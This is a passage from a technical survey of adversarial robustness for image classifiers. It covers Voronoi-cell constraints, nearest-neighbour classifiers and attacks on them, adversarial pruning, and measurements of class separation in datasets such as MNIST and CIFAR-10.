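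Later work has used the cells more than the training method. Kim and colleagues use them for testing. Their adversary must stay within both the perturbation budget and the test point's Voronoi cell, which prevents the collisions that make ordinary robust accuracy favour a classifier that ignores its input. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, describe the Voronoi defence but use cells to repair faulty networks. A logic solver changes a few of a network's weights until it provably meets a safety requirement. To preserve the network's other behaviour, they sample random inputs, build the Voronoi cells around them, and have the solver keep the original network's label in as many cells as it can. Their networks have two inputs and at most 162 parameters, so they can construct the cells exactly, which is impossible for images.

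### Methods that set a radius for each point

Other researchers have also tried to avoid a single radius, usually by using the network's behaviour to set how far each adversary may go. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji and colleagues, 2019) gives every training image its own ball. All the balls have the same radius during a warm-up, usually 10 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. After that, according to *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023), an image's radius grows by a constant factor if the latest attack on it failed and shrinks by a constant factor if the attack succeeded. The motivation is close to that of the Voronoi constraint, since Balaji and colleagues argue that some images are more vulnerable because they lie closer to another class.

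Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2019, works directly on the distance from each image to the decision boundary. In the notation of *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big\{\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}L(\theta,x_j,y_j)\Big\}$$

Here S⁺ contains the training images that the network currently classifies correctly and S⁻ those it misclassifies, d_θ is the distance to the boundary, and β sets the balance between the two sums. With d_max = 0.3, a correctly classified image 0.1 from the boundary adds 0.2 to the total, and one more than 0.3 away adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the boundary away from correctly classified images until it is d_max away, and trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way. Calculating d_θ exactly takes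 too much computation, so MMA training estimates it with a search based on PGD.

Both methods set their radii using the current network, while the Voronoi constraint is fixed by the training data. Instance-adaptive training assigns a small ball to an image that is hard for the network to classify, even if no image of another class is near it. The Voronoi constraint allows larger perturbations of such an image, but it depends on pixel distances, and two photographs with similar pixels can show different things.

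These methods have had discouraging results under strong attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), which proposes a competing method that gives larger radii to images that are already robust, reports that MMA training was no more robust than standard adversarial training against attacks such as AutoAttack. Enlarging all the balls has a small effect on CIFAR-10. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a network trained at radius 8.8/255 reached 82.13% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy against perturbations of the usual radius, 8/255. The paper describes the benefit of tuning the radius as marginal.

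The clearest cautionary example is geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which keeps the same ball for every image but changes how much each image counts in the loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it. Images that need only a few steps get large weights, and "guarded" images, which need many, get small ones. The aim is to keep the many guarded images from outweighing the few that an attack can still change.

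On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, GAIRAT had a robust accuracy of 53.76% against PGD with 20 steps, seven points higher than standard adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) ran the same attack but multiplied the network's logits, the raw class scores from which it calculates probabilities, by 10 before computing the loss. The accuracy fell to 43.89%.

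The arithmetic of the loss explains how this can happen. For a network with logits z and probabilities p, the gradient that the attack follows is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_x\,(z_j-z_y)$$

Each wrong class j pulls the image in its own direction, with a strength equal to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, its closest rival 0.9 and the eight other classes 0.5 each. The rival then has only 16% of the total pull, and most of the rest is towards classes that are farther away. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 87%, so the attack moves mainly towards the nearest boundary. But if the network is already very confident, the same scaling pushes the probabilities of all the wrong classes towards zero, and the gradient can disappear.

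Standard adversarial training showed this second pattern, with 52.61% accuracy against the scaled attack and 46.73% against the ordinary one, so its true robustness is at most 46.73%. Under a stronger version of PGD with five random restarts, the lowest accuracies Hitaj and colleagues report are 46.08% for standard training and 43.27% for GAIRAT, which reverses GAIRAT's apparent lead. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that the accuracy of GAIRAT, and of a similar method called MAIL, tends to fall as the logits grow. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of that paper's own method further than scaling did, so scaling is not the hardest test.

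Running PGD for 200 very fine steps hardly changed GAIRAT's accuracy, because every step followed the same misleading gradient. The 300 steps that Khoury lists for MNIST offer no more protection against this kind of error, and neither does FGSM, which follows the same loss. Voronoi training might even make the error more likely, because the adversary moves training examples towards the boundaries between classes, where a network cannot be confident, and the scaled attack exposed the problem in a network with low confidence around its training points. Rerunning the tests on the MNIST network with scaled logits would settle the question and take little compute.

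The Voronoi constraint may help because its limits follow the data or because its cells are elongated, and the instance-adaptive methods also suggest a control that would separate these two benefits. The largest ball around x that fits inside R(x) has a radius of half the distance from x to the nearest training point of another class. Training on these balls would keep limits that follow the data but lose the elongated shape, and it would need only one number per image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell have in effect run this experiment on PLANES. Every training point there has a partner on the other plane at a distance of exactly 2, so the balls would all have radius 1, which is what their ball-trained networks used. The improvement of 0.05 must therefore come from the shape of the region or from differences in how the two adversaries search it. On MNIST they tried only balls of a single size,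 so a suitable radius for each digit might do as well as the cells.

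## The nearest-neighbour classifier as the robust ideal

A network that solved the Voronoi training problem perfectly would make the same predictions as the nearest-neighbour classifier. Kim and colleagues arrived at the same classifier while looking for a better way to test robustness. At large budgets, where the balls around data points overlap, the usual measure can favour a classifier that ignores its input, and a small budget tests only the immediate surroundings of each point. Kim and colleagues wanted to test at greater distances, partly because Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein had shown in 2019 that networks with certified robustness at small budgets could still be fooled by changes that were large in norm but hardly altered what the images showed.

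### A score that combines the cell and the ball

Their adversary has to stay inside both the ball and the Voronoi cell:

$$R_\varepsilon(x)=\mathrm{Vor}(x)\cap B(x,\varepsilon)$$

Here B(x, ε) is the ball of radius ε around x, and the cell excludes its walls. The Voronoi-epsilon score is the share of data points x for which the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in R_ε(x). With the class A point at (1, 1), the class B point at (2, 1), and ε = 1, the cell wall at x = 1.5 cuts a slice off each ball, so the two regions no longer overlap. The sensible classifier, whose usual robust accuracy is zero, now scores 100%, while the classifier that always answers A still scores 50%.

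The two measures are equal when ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points. By the triangle inequality, every point within ε of x is then closer to x than to any other data point. The whole ball therefore lies inside the cell, so restricting it to the cell removes nothing.

As ε grows, the region fills more and more of the cell. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier scores 100% and any other classifier with this score differs from it only on the cell walls.

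Nearest neighbour scores 100% at every ε. Every point strictly inside the cell of x has x as its closest data point, so the classifier gives it the label of x, which is the label that counts as correct.

To prove uniqueness, suppose that a classifier f also reaches 100% in the limit. The regions only grow with ε, so the score cannot rise, and f must have scored 100% at every ε. Since the data set is finite, this means that f makes no error in any region. Any point x′ that is not on a wall lies in the cell of some data point x, and it belongs to R_ε(x) once ε reaches its distance from x. So f gives x′ the label of x, as nearest neighbour does.

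At large budgets, the score measures how closely a classifier agrees with nearest neighbour. Kim and colleagues add that many defences with small budgets are implicitly attempts to copy nearest neighbour close to the data. That is true, but it is weak support for nearest neighbour. When the balls around the data points are too small to touch, every classifier with perfect robust accuracy gives the same labels inside them, though these classifiers can disagree everywhere else.

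The theorem also covers only the points that define the cells, and Kim and colleagues explicitly set generalisation aside. If the training images define the cells, a classifier can score 100% and still be wrong on most new images. If the test images define them, the classifier that scores 100% is a nearest-neighbour classifier built from the test images and their labels, which nobody has in advance.

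The Voronoi-epsilon adversary has a further weakness, which is that it cannot cross the walls between points of the same class. Suppose 100 class A points lie along a line at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and a classifier gives the wrong label only between 0.502 and 0.504. With ε = 0.1, an ordinary adversary can reach this interval from 20 of the points, so robust accuracy is 80%. The Voronoi-epsilon adversary can reach it only from the point at 0.50, whose cell contains it, so the score is 99%. Adding data can therefore raise the score of a classifier that has not changed. A possible remedy is to use only the walls between classes, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's training method does. Nearest neighbour would still score 100%, and all 20 failures in this example would count.

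### Attacks made for nearest neighbour

The nearest-neighbour classifier is robust by construction on its training data. On new inputs, its robustness depends on the attack. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested it on MNIST in 2018, it still labelled 78% of the digits correctly on adversarial examples made for a neural network with a max-norm budget of 0.5, but an attack made for nearest neighbour did fool it.

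The 78% cannot be the nearest-neighbour classifier's true robustness. At that budget, an adversary can turn every digit into the same grey image, and any classifier's label for that image can be right for only one of the ten digits. The attack behind the 78% was designed to fool a different classifier.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) describe an optimal attack on the single-nearest-neighbour classifier in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, and credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with finding it at about the same time. The attack considers every Voronoi cell whose training point has a different label from the one the classifier gives the input. It finds the closest point to the input in each of these cells, then keeps the closest of them all. Each search is a quadratic program in the Euclidean norm and a linear program in the max norm. No closer point can change the label,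 so the distance to the chosen point also certifies how robust the classifier is at that input.

Yang and colleagues compared the exact attack with three older ones on nine two-class data sets, using the max norm and features scaled from 0 to 1. The best older attack produced perturbations 1.2 to 2.8 times as long as necessary. On MNIST ones and sevens, the average perturbation was 0.161 for the best older attack and 0.070 for the exact one. Yang and colleagues first compressed each digit to 25 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so these distances don't measure pixel changes.

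### Voting among more neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives every training point its own cell, including mislabelled points. The usual remedy is to take a majority vote among the k closest training points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri studied in 2018 how large k has to be when the same input can belong to either class with some probability. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's summary of the result, the classifier is not robust if k is a small constant, but it is if k grows at least in proportion to √(d·n·log n), where n is the number of training points and d the number of dimensions.

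If one label in ten is wrong, then as the data become denser, every input gets a mislabelled training point very close to it, and an adversary only has to move the input next to that point. With k = 3, the adversary needs a place where at least two of the three closest points are mislabelled. About 3% of random triples have such a majority, so dense data will contain such a place near every input too. With k in the thousands, the vote is almost never wrong, wherever the adversary moves the input.

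The required k is manageable in low dimensions. With 50,000 training points in two dimensions, √(d·n·log n) is about 1,000. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is about 41,000, but each class has only 5,000 training images, so most of the votes would come from other classes whatever the input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present their own guarantee as complementary, since it assumes that every point has one certain label, in which case a single neighbour is enough.

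Voting makes exact attacks on the classifier harder to compute. The vote is constant within each higher-order Voronoi cell, the set of positions that share the same k closest training points. With 1,000 training points and k = 3, there are up to 166 million such cells, too many to check one by one.

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, by Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, proposes an attack that searches outwards from the input. It starts in the cell that contains the input and lists that cell's walls in order of distance from the input. It crosses the closest wall and checks the vote on the other side. If the vote has not changed, the attack adds the new cell's walls to the list and crosses the closest remaining one. When it reaches a cell with a different vote, the wall it has just crossed contains the closest adversarial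 example, because it has already searched everything nearer. If it runs out of time first, the distance to the last wall it crossed is a lower bound on the classifier's robustness at that input.

Sitawarin and colleagues find a cell's walls quickly by using the fact that neighbouring cells differ by exactly one of their k training points. They prove that the replacement point must be a neighbour of at least one of the k in the ordinary Voronoi diagram. For large data sets, they check only a fixed number of the training points closest to each of the k, which can miss a wall and so gives up the guarantee.

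They tested this faster version on 100 random inputs from each of seven data sets and averaged the results over 10 runs. Its Euclidean perturbations were on average 11% shorter than those of the best of three earlier attacks for k = 3, 8% shorter for k = 5 and 4% shorter for k = 7. The improvement reached about 25% on two data sets with k = 3, but was only 3% on two classes from Fashion-MNIST. With k = 7, the new attack was slightly worse than the best earlier one on three of the seven data sets. It could also take ten times as long as the next best attack.

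On most of the data sets, the perturbations grew with k, the number of neighbours that vote. On the forest cover type data, the average perturbation rose from 0.145 for k = 3 to 0.215 for k = 7. This fits Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's result, but part of the rise may come from the attack, which has more cells to search at larger k and is more likely to miss the closest one.

### Removing the training points that are too close

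A defender can also remove training points instead of adding votes. For a chosen radius r, adversarial pruning, which Yang and colleagues introduced, deletes as few training points as possible so that the remaining points of different classes are at least 2r apart. Any classifier that relies on nearby training points can then use the remaining points.

The task is to delete as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this quickly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, but a simple greedy method achieves the same separation by deleting at most twice as many points as necessary.

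For the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, Yang and colleagues divided the average distance to the closest adversarial example with each defence by the average distance without it, so a ratio above 1 means the defence helped. They used r = 0.3 throughout, and the table shows results for four of their nine data sets.

| Data | Distance without a defence | Ratio after adversarial training | Ratio after pruning |
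|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 0.066 | 0.61 | 4.38 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.83 | 4.69 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.070 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.075 | 0.83 | 1.19 |

Adversarial training made the nearest-neighbour classifier less robust on eight of the nine data sets. Here it meant adding, for each training point, an attacked copy up to 0.3 away with the original label. For a neural network, such a copy can be one example among many, but in a nearest-neighbour classifier it gets its own cell, possibly deep among points of another class, which is probably why robustness fell.

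Pruning helped on all nine. But the ratios are computed only on inputs that the classifier gets right, so they don't reflect lost accuracy. A classifier that gave the same answer everywhere would have no adversarial examples, and its ratio would be infinite. This may partly explain the large gains on the first two data sets, because pruning enforced a separation of 0.6 there, at least about ten times the original distance to an adversarial example.

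### The classifier that pruning approximates

Pruning has a theoretical target, the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can have at budget r on the true distribution of the data. Yang and colleagues construct it by choosing a region S_j for each class j. The regions must be at least 2r apart, and they must contain as much correctly labelled probability as possible:

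$$\max_{S_1,\dots,S_C}\ \sum_{j=1}^{C}\Pr\big[x\in S_j \text{ and } y=j\big]\qquad\text{with } S_1,\dots,S_C \text{ at least } 2r \text{ apart}$$

The classifier answers j at every point within r of S_j, and it may answer anything elsewhere.

No classifier can do better than the r-optimal classifier. For any classifier f, let T_j be the set of points to which f assigns label j and keeps assigning it under every change smaller than r. If a point of T_1 and a point of T_2 were less than 2r apart, their midpoint would be less than r from both, and f would have to give it both labels. The sets T_j are therefore at least 2r apart, so they are one of the candidates in the maximisation, and the probability they capture cannot exceed the maximum. At r = 0 the constraint disappears and the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives every input its most probable label.

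The target differs from both nearest neighbour and pruning when, for example, 40% of the data lies at 0 with label A, 20% at 1 with label B, and 40% at 2 with label A. Nearest neighbour has decision boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5, so an adversary with a budget of 0.6 can fool it on every input. Moving the boundaries to 0.7 and 1.3 protects the A points and gives 80% robust accuracy, the best possible at this budget. Clean accuracy stays at 100% because the B points, though easy to attack, are still classified correctly when left unperturbed. Pruning with r = 0.6 deletes the B points, so nearest neighbour then predicts A everywhere. This also gives 80% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy falls to 80%.

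Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) study in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* whether a classifier reaches this optimum as the training set grows. They call a method r-consistent if, with enough data, its robust accuracy at any budget slightly below r comes as close as desired to the best possible at r. For data with two classes more than 2r apart, they prove that nearest neighbour is r-consistent, and so is a vote among k neighbours if k, as a fraction of the training set, tends to zero. The reason resembles the one behind the δ-cover guarantee. As the random training set grows, almost every input has a training point of its own class very close to it, so an input that an adversary moves by less than r stays closer to that class than to the other.

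Some methods with good clean accuracy fail this test. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes, splits any box that holds too many training points, and takes a majority vote in each box. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri spread half the data evenly between 0 and 0.25 with a positive label, and the other half between 0.5 and 1 with a negative label. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty, so it gets the default negative label. Every positive point between 0.15 and 0.25 is then within 0.1 of a wrong answer, which limits robust accuracy to 80% at a perturbation budget of 0.1, however much data there is. The nearest-neighbour classifier puts its decision boundary near 0.375, midway between the classes, and its robust accuracy approaches 100% as the data grows.

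When classes overlap, the same result holds for nearest neighbour after adversarial pruning, for any distribution. In an experiment with two interlocking crescents, the robust accuracy of nearest neighbour approached 100% on noiseless data, compared with 50% for the histogram. With noise and pruning, it approached 80%, compared with 70% for the histogram.

These results hold only in the limit of infinite data, and they give no rate of convergence. The δ-cover guarantee needs a number of points exponential in the dimension of the data manifold, so it may be impossible to collect enough photographs to approach that limit.

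### What the ideal is worth on photographs

The nearest-neighbour classifier on raw CIFAR-10 pixels labels fewer than half of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and 99.5% for the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, eleven times the standard perturbation budget, but the subject is still easy to recognise. The closest training image often has a similar background and overall brightness.

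This is a serious problem for a method that takes Voronoi cells as the ground truth. More than half of all new photographs lie in the cell of a training image with a different label, so a network that solved the Voronoi training problem perfectly would misclassify them. Its robust accuracy would be below 50% at every budget, because robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. Voronoi training can therefore be useful on photographs only if the network does not fully solve the training problem.

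The low accuracy also shows that the sampling guarantee for nearest neighbour does not apply to CIFAR-10. If the training images were dense enough to meet its condition for even a tiny budget, nearest neighbour would make no errors on the data manifold, apart from ties. It misclassifies most test images, so either the sample is far too sparse or the classes are not separated as the theory assumes. More data would help in principle, since Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the nearest-neighbour boundary approaches the decision axis as the sample becomes denser.

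The Voronoi cells can still be used close to the training images. If a training image is changed by less than half its distance to the nearest image of another class, it stays inside the region that the Voronoi constraint allows, and if the change is small, it probably still shows the same thing. The problems arise in the far parts of the cells, the parts that distinguish the Voronoi constraint from a suitable ball.

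### Changing the distance

The theorem of Kim and colleagues does not depend on measuring distance in pixels, and they point out that the distance can be learned. A neural network could turn each image into a list of features, and the Voronoi cells could then be built from the features of the training images. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel combined nearest neighbours with a network in a similar way, hoping to make the network more robust and easier to interpret.

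Accuracy would improve, but robustness need not follow. Suppose that a change of length s in the pixels moves the features by at most K·s. If an image's features are a distance m from the nearest wall, the classifier is certain to withstand any pixel change shorter than

$$\frac{m}{K}$$

With m = 2 and K = 100 this is 0.02, a twenty-fifth of the usual Euclidean budget. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples because small pixel changes can move their features a long way, so K is large. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked such combined classifiers by replacing the vote with a smooth approximation and following its gradient.

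PCA is at the other extreme. It projects an image onto a few directions, which cannot lengthen a Euclidean distance, so K is at most 1 without rescaling. PCA therefore keeps all the robustness of the cells in pixel terms, but it is too simple for recognising what is in a photograph. A learned distance that is both accurate and hard to disturb would already solve most of the problem the cells were meant to solve.

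A learned distance also weakens the case for the Voronoi-epsilon score. Kim and colleagues favour the score partly because it needs only the data and a distance, whereas rival proposals need a reference model to decide the correct label. But a learned distance is itself a model, so two laboratories that trained different ones would get different scores for the same classifier.

### Nearest neighbour written as a network

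A network that classifies by nearest neighbour can also be built directly, without training. Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Voronoi Networks* how to do this with three layers, and they note that similar constructions go back to the early 1990s.

The first layer has one unit for every ordered pair of training points, x_i and x_j. The unit computes the difference of two squared distances:

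$$h_{ij}(x)=\|x-x_j\|^2-\|x-x_i\|^2 = 2(x_i-x_j)\cdot x+\|x_j\|^2-\|x_i\|^2$$

The term ‖x‖² cancels, so h_ij is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which a single unit can compute. The unit outputs 1 if h_ij is at least zero, meaning that x is at least as close to x_i as to x_j, and 0 otherwise. For the A point at (1, 1) and the B point at (2, 1), h_ij is 3 − 2x₁, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x. It changes sign at the wall, x₁ = 1.5.

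The second layer has one unit for each training point. The unit adds up that point's comparisons with the other training points and switches on only if the point is closer to x in all of them, which happens exactly when x is in the point's Voronoi cell. For a vote among k neighbours, the unit also switches on if up to k − 1 other points are closer. The third layer averages the labels of the points whose units are on.

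Verma and colleagues also give a version with ReLU units, which ordinary networks use. The first layer measures the amount by which each comparison fails, and the second layer adds up these amounts for each training point. A point with no failures gets an activation of 1, which falls to zero as the total rises to a chosen width. The network matches nearest neighbour exactly wherever the squared distances to the closest and second closest training points differ by at least that width. Close to a wall, the output blends neighbouring cells.

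For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the first layer of the exact network would have about 2.5 billion units with 3,072 weights each, or nearly 8 trillion weights. Verma and colleagues therefore sample the comparisons, hence "random" in the name. Sampling makes the cells too large, as checking only 10 images per class does in Voronoi training. If each of the 50,000 images is compared with 999 others chosen at random, an average of 50 cells are switched on at once, so the network no longer computes nearest neighbour.

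They use these networks mainly to encode tables of data for another model, and did not build them for robustness. They leave image models outside their scope. Their experiments test how well the sampled networks recover the true nearest neighbour, how much the encoding helps on tables, and whether people can interpret it. They include MNIST to illustrate interpretability, and a linear classifier on the encoded digits reaches 91% accuracy. The exact version computes the same function as nearest neighbour, so it has the same adversarial examples and the same low accuracy on photographs.

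## How far apart the classes lie in image data sets

Nearest neighbour has poor accuracy on CIFAR-10, possibly because the classes lie too close together or because the training images are too sparse. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested the first explanation in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the gaps between classes in four image data sets.

They call data r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, which means the reach is at least r. They measured the max-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label and kept the smallest of these distances. They then did the same from each test image to the training images.

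| Data set | Budget in their experiments | Smallest gap, training to training | Half that gap | Smallest gap, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.3685 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

SVHN consists of photographs of house-number digits, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine. Both contain identical images with different labels, which would make the gap between classes zero. In SVHN, one image appears twice, labelled 1 and 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues removed these three of the 73,257 training examples. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three images that each appear once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images.

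Yang and colleagues describe the gaps between classes as three to seven times the usual perturbation budget. Half the gap is a fairer comparison, because an adversary can move images of both classes towards each other. That is 3.4 times the usual budget for CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 times for SVHN.

In MNIST, boxes around digits with different labels do not overlap at the standard budget of 0.3. At 0.4, one of the radii at which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network on boxes, at least one pair overlaps, so no network can classify every point in both boxes correctly. Boxes of this radius overlap when the digits are less than 0.8 apart. At most about 5% of digits can have a neighbour with another label within that distance, because the average distance to the nearest such neighbour is 0.990 and no distance can exceed 1.

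On CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest image with another label is 0.479. A typical image could therefore have a box of radius 0.24, more than twice what the closest pair of differently labelled images allows. The Voronoi constraint tries to use this extra room, although changing every pixel by 0.24 can make a photograph hard to recognise.

### What random labels reveal

Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement after giving every image a random label. The smallest gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and they conclude that the real classes are much better separated than random ones. But 0.125 is still twice the 0.063 needed at the usual attack budget of 8/255, so even with random labels some classifier is right on every training image under every attack of that size. Separation at this scale mostly reflects how far apart any two photographs are, pixel by pixel.

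The averages support this reading. The average distance to the nearest image with another label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. When images are randomly assigned one of ten labels, the nearest image usually has a different label, so 0.476 is close to the average distance to the nearest image with any label. With the real labels, the nearest image from another class is therefore hardly farther away, on average, than the nearest image overall, which explains why nearest-neighbour classification does so badly.

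The nearest-neighbour guarantee requires every new image to have a training image within 2(reach − ε). If the reach is 0.106, this distance is 0.15 at a budget of ε = 8/255. The nearest training image to a typical test image is about 0.47 away, three times too far. Even if the data manifold had only 10 dimensions, covering it three times as finely would take about 59,000 times as many images.

### Why separation is enough for a robust classifier

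Yang and colleagues prove that if the data are r-separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Let X⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all images that class i can produce. For any input x, each class gets a score, which is the distance from x to the class divided by r:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}\big(x,X^{(i)}\big)}{r}$$

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score, and the proof depends on how fast the scores can change. A function is locally Lipschitz around x, with constant L and radius r, if moving the input from x by any distance t up to r changes the output by at most L·t. Moving the input a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most t/r, so the constant is 1/r.

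An image x of class y has a score of 0 for y, because it belongs to that class, and a score of at least 2 for every other class, because every other class is at least 2r away. After an adversary moves x a distance t, the score for y is at most t/r and every other score is at least 2 − t/r. If t is less than r, the score for y is below 1 and the others are above 1, so the label does not change. At exactly r there can be a tie. For CIFAR-10, with r = 0.106 and perturbations of up to 8/255, the score for the correct class stays below 0.30 and the others stay above 1.70.

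The boundary of this classifier is the decision axis, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already shown to separate the tubes at any budget below the reach. The new result is that a slowly varying function can produce this boundary. The argument also applies to any network with a small Lipschitz constant around the image and a large enough gap between its outputs.

Nobody can build this classifier for photographs, because it needs every image that each class can produce. If it uses only the training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier. The measured gaps also come from finite samples, so they may be larger than the true gaps but never smaller, because adding images can't increase the distance between the closest pair. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the true classes may be closer than they measured, but argue that such close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets.

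Some ordinary networks were trained with the test images included, to check that such networks can represent a robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.031. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 99.90%. The networks therefore had enough capacity, but because they were trained on the test images, the experiment gives no evidence that training can find such a classifier from the training images alone.

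### Where trained networks fall short

Yang and colleagues then compared training methods that use only the training images. To measure smoothness, they searched the box around each test image for the change that moved the network's outputs most relative to the size of the change, and averaged these ratios. A lower average means a smoother network. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, under an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients of the loss, and TRADES adds a penalty for any change in the network's output within the box.

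| Training method | Clean accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 425.71 | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 28.53 | 22.03% | 19.15% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 26.23 | 91.10% | 42.11% |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 13.05 | 89.45% | 46.05% |

The robust methods produce much smoother networks than ordinary training, but smoothness alone does not make a network robust. Gradient regularisation gave almost the same Lipschitz constant as adversarial training but less than half the robust accuracy. The second condition in the proof likely explains this gap, since a smooth network whose outputs are close together can still change its label after a small change to the input.

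After adversarial training, the network withstands the attack on 91% of training images but only 42% of new images, so the main problem is generalisation. The gap was much smaller on Restricted ImageNet, about 8 points, but the attack budget there was only 0.005.

Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap between training and test accuracy with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. On SVHN, dropout with TRADES raised robust test accuracy under PGD from 58.12% to 63.24% and shrank the gap from 23.88 points to 5.97. On CIFAR-10, dropout reduced the gap for adversarial training from 49.94 points to 44.05, but only because the network fitted its training images less well, and robust test accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%.

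*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tracked the average distance from images to the decision boundary during training on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images than ordinary training did. The attacks used the max norm, yet the Euclidean distance also grew for many images.

The distance to the decision boundary also depends on the direction. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) sorted directions by how finely the change varies across the image. After adversarial training, the boundary was much farther away in the directions with the finest patterns, and the distances for training and test images were almost equal. These were typical distances along chosen directions, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst direction at each image, so the result is compatible with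 the gap that Yang and colleagues found.

The added distance can still be too small. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) estimated distances for ResNet-18 networks on CINIC-10, a data set of small photographs, using DeepFool, an attack that searches for a nearby point on the decision boundary. For the network trained against max-norm attacks, the estimated mean distance was smaller than the largest perturbation allowed in training. DeepFool can miss the closest point, so the true mean is no larger than the estimate.

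### The best robust accuracy any classifier could reach

The smallest gap between classes only gives the perturbation size at which the first two images from different classes can be perturbed into the same image. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible to find how much accuracy is lost at larger perturbation sizes.

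Take n images from each of two classes. Two images of different classes collide if they are at most 2ε apart, so that the adversary can turn both into the same input. Now match colliding images into pairs, using each image at most once, and let M be the largest number of pairs possible. Each pair costs at least one error, so

$$\min_h\ \text{robust error}(h)=\frac{M}{2n}$$

If 400 such pairs exist among 2,000 images per class, no classifier can have a robust error below 10%. An image that collides with fifty images of the other class still counts only once, because a classifier can misclassify that one image and still classify the fifty correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches the bound. For finite sets, the result is essentially a classical theorem about matchings. Adversarial pruning uses the same mathematics to delete as few points as possible when there are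 two classes.

They applied it to classes 3 and 7 of three data sets, with 2,000 training images from each class. In the max norm, the minimum error on CIFAR-10 stayed at zero up to a budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. This limit is higher than the 0.106 from Yang and colleagues' measurements because 4,000 images of two classes contain far fewer close pairs than 50,000 images of ten. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the minimum error was almost always zero below a budget of 0.5, at which every image can be changed to the same grey.

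In the Euclidean norm, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bound with the errors of networks trained adversarially for the same task. The networks' errors were above the bound, and the gap grew with the adversary's budget. Training stopped converging at budgets above 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Yet the two CIFAR-10 classes were the farthest apart of the three pairs, measured by the budget an adversary would need to reduce the best classifier to guessing.

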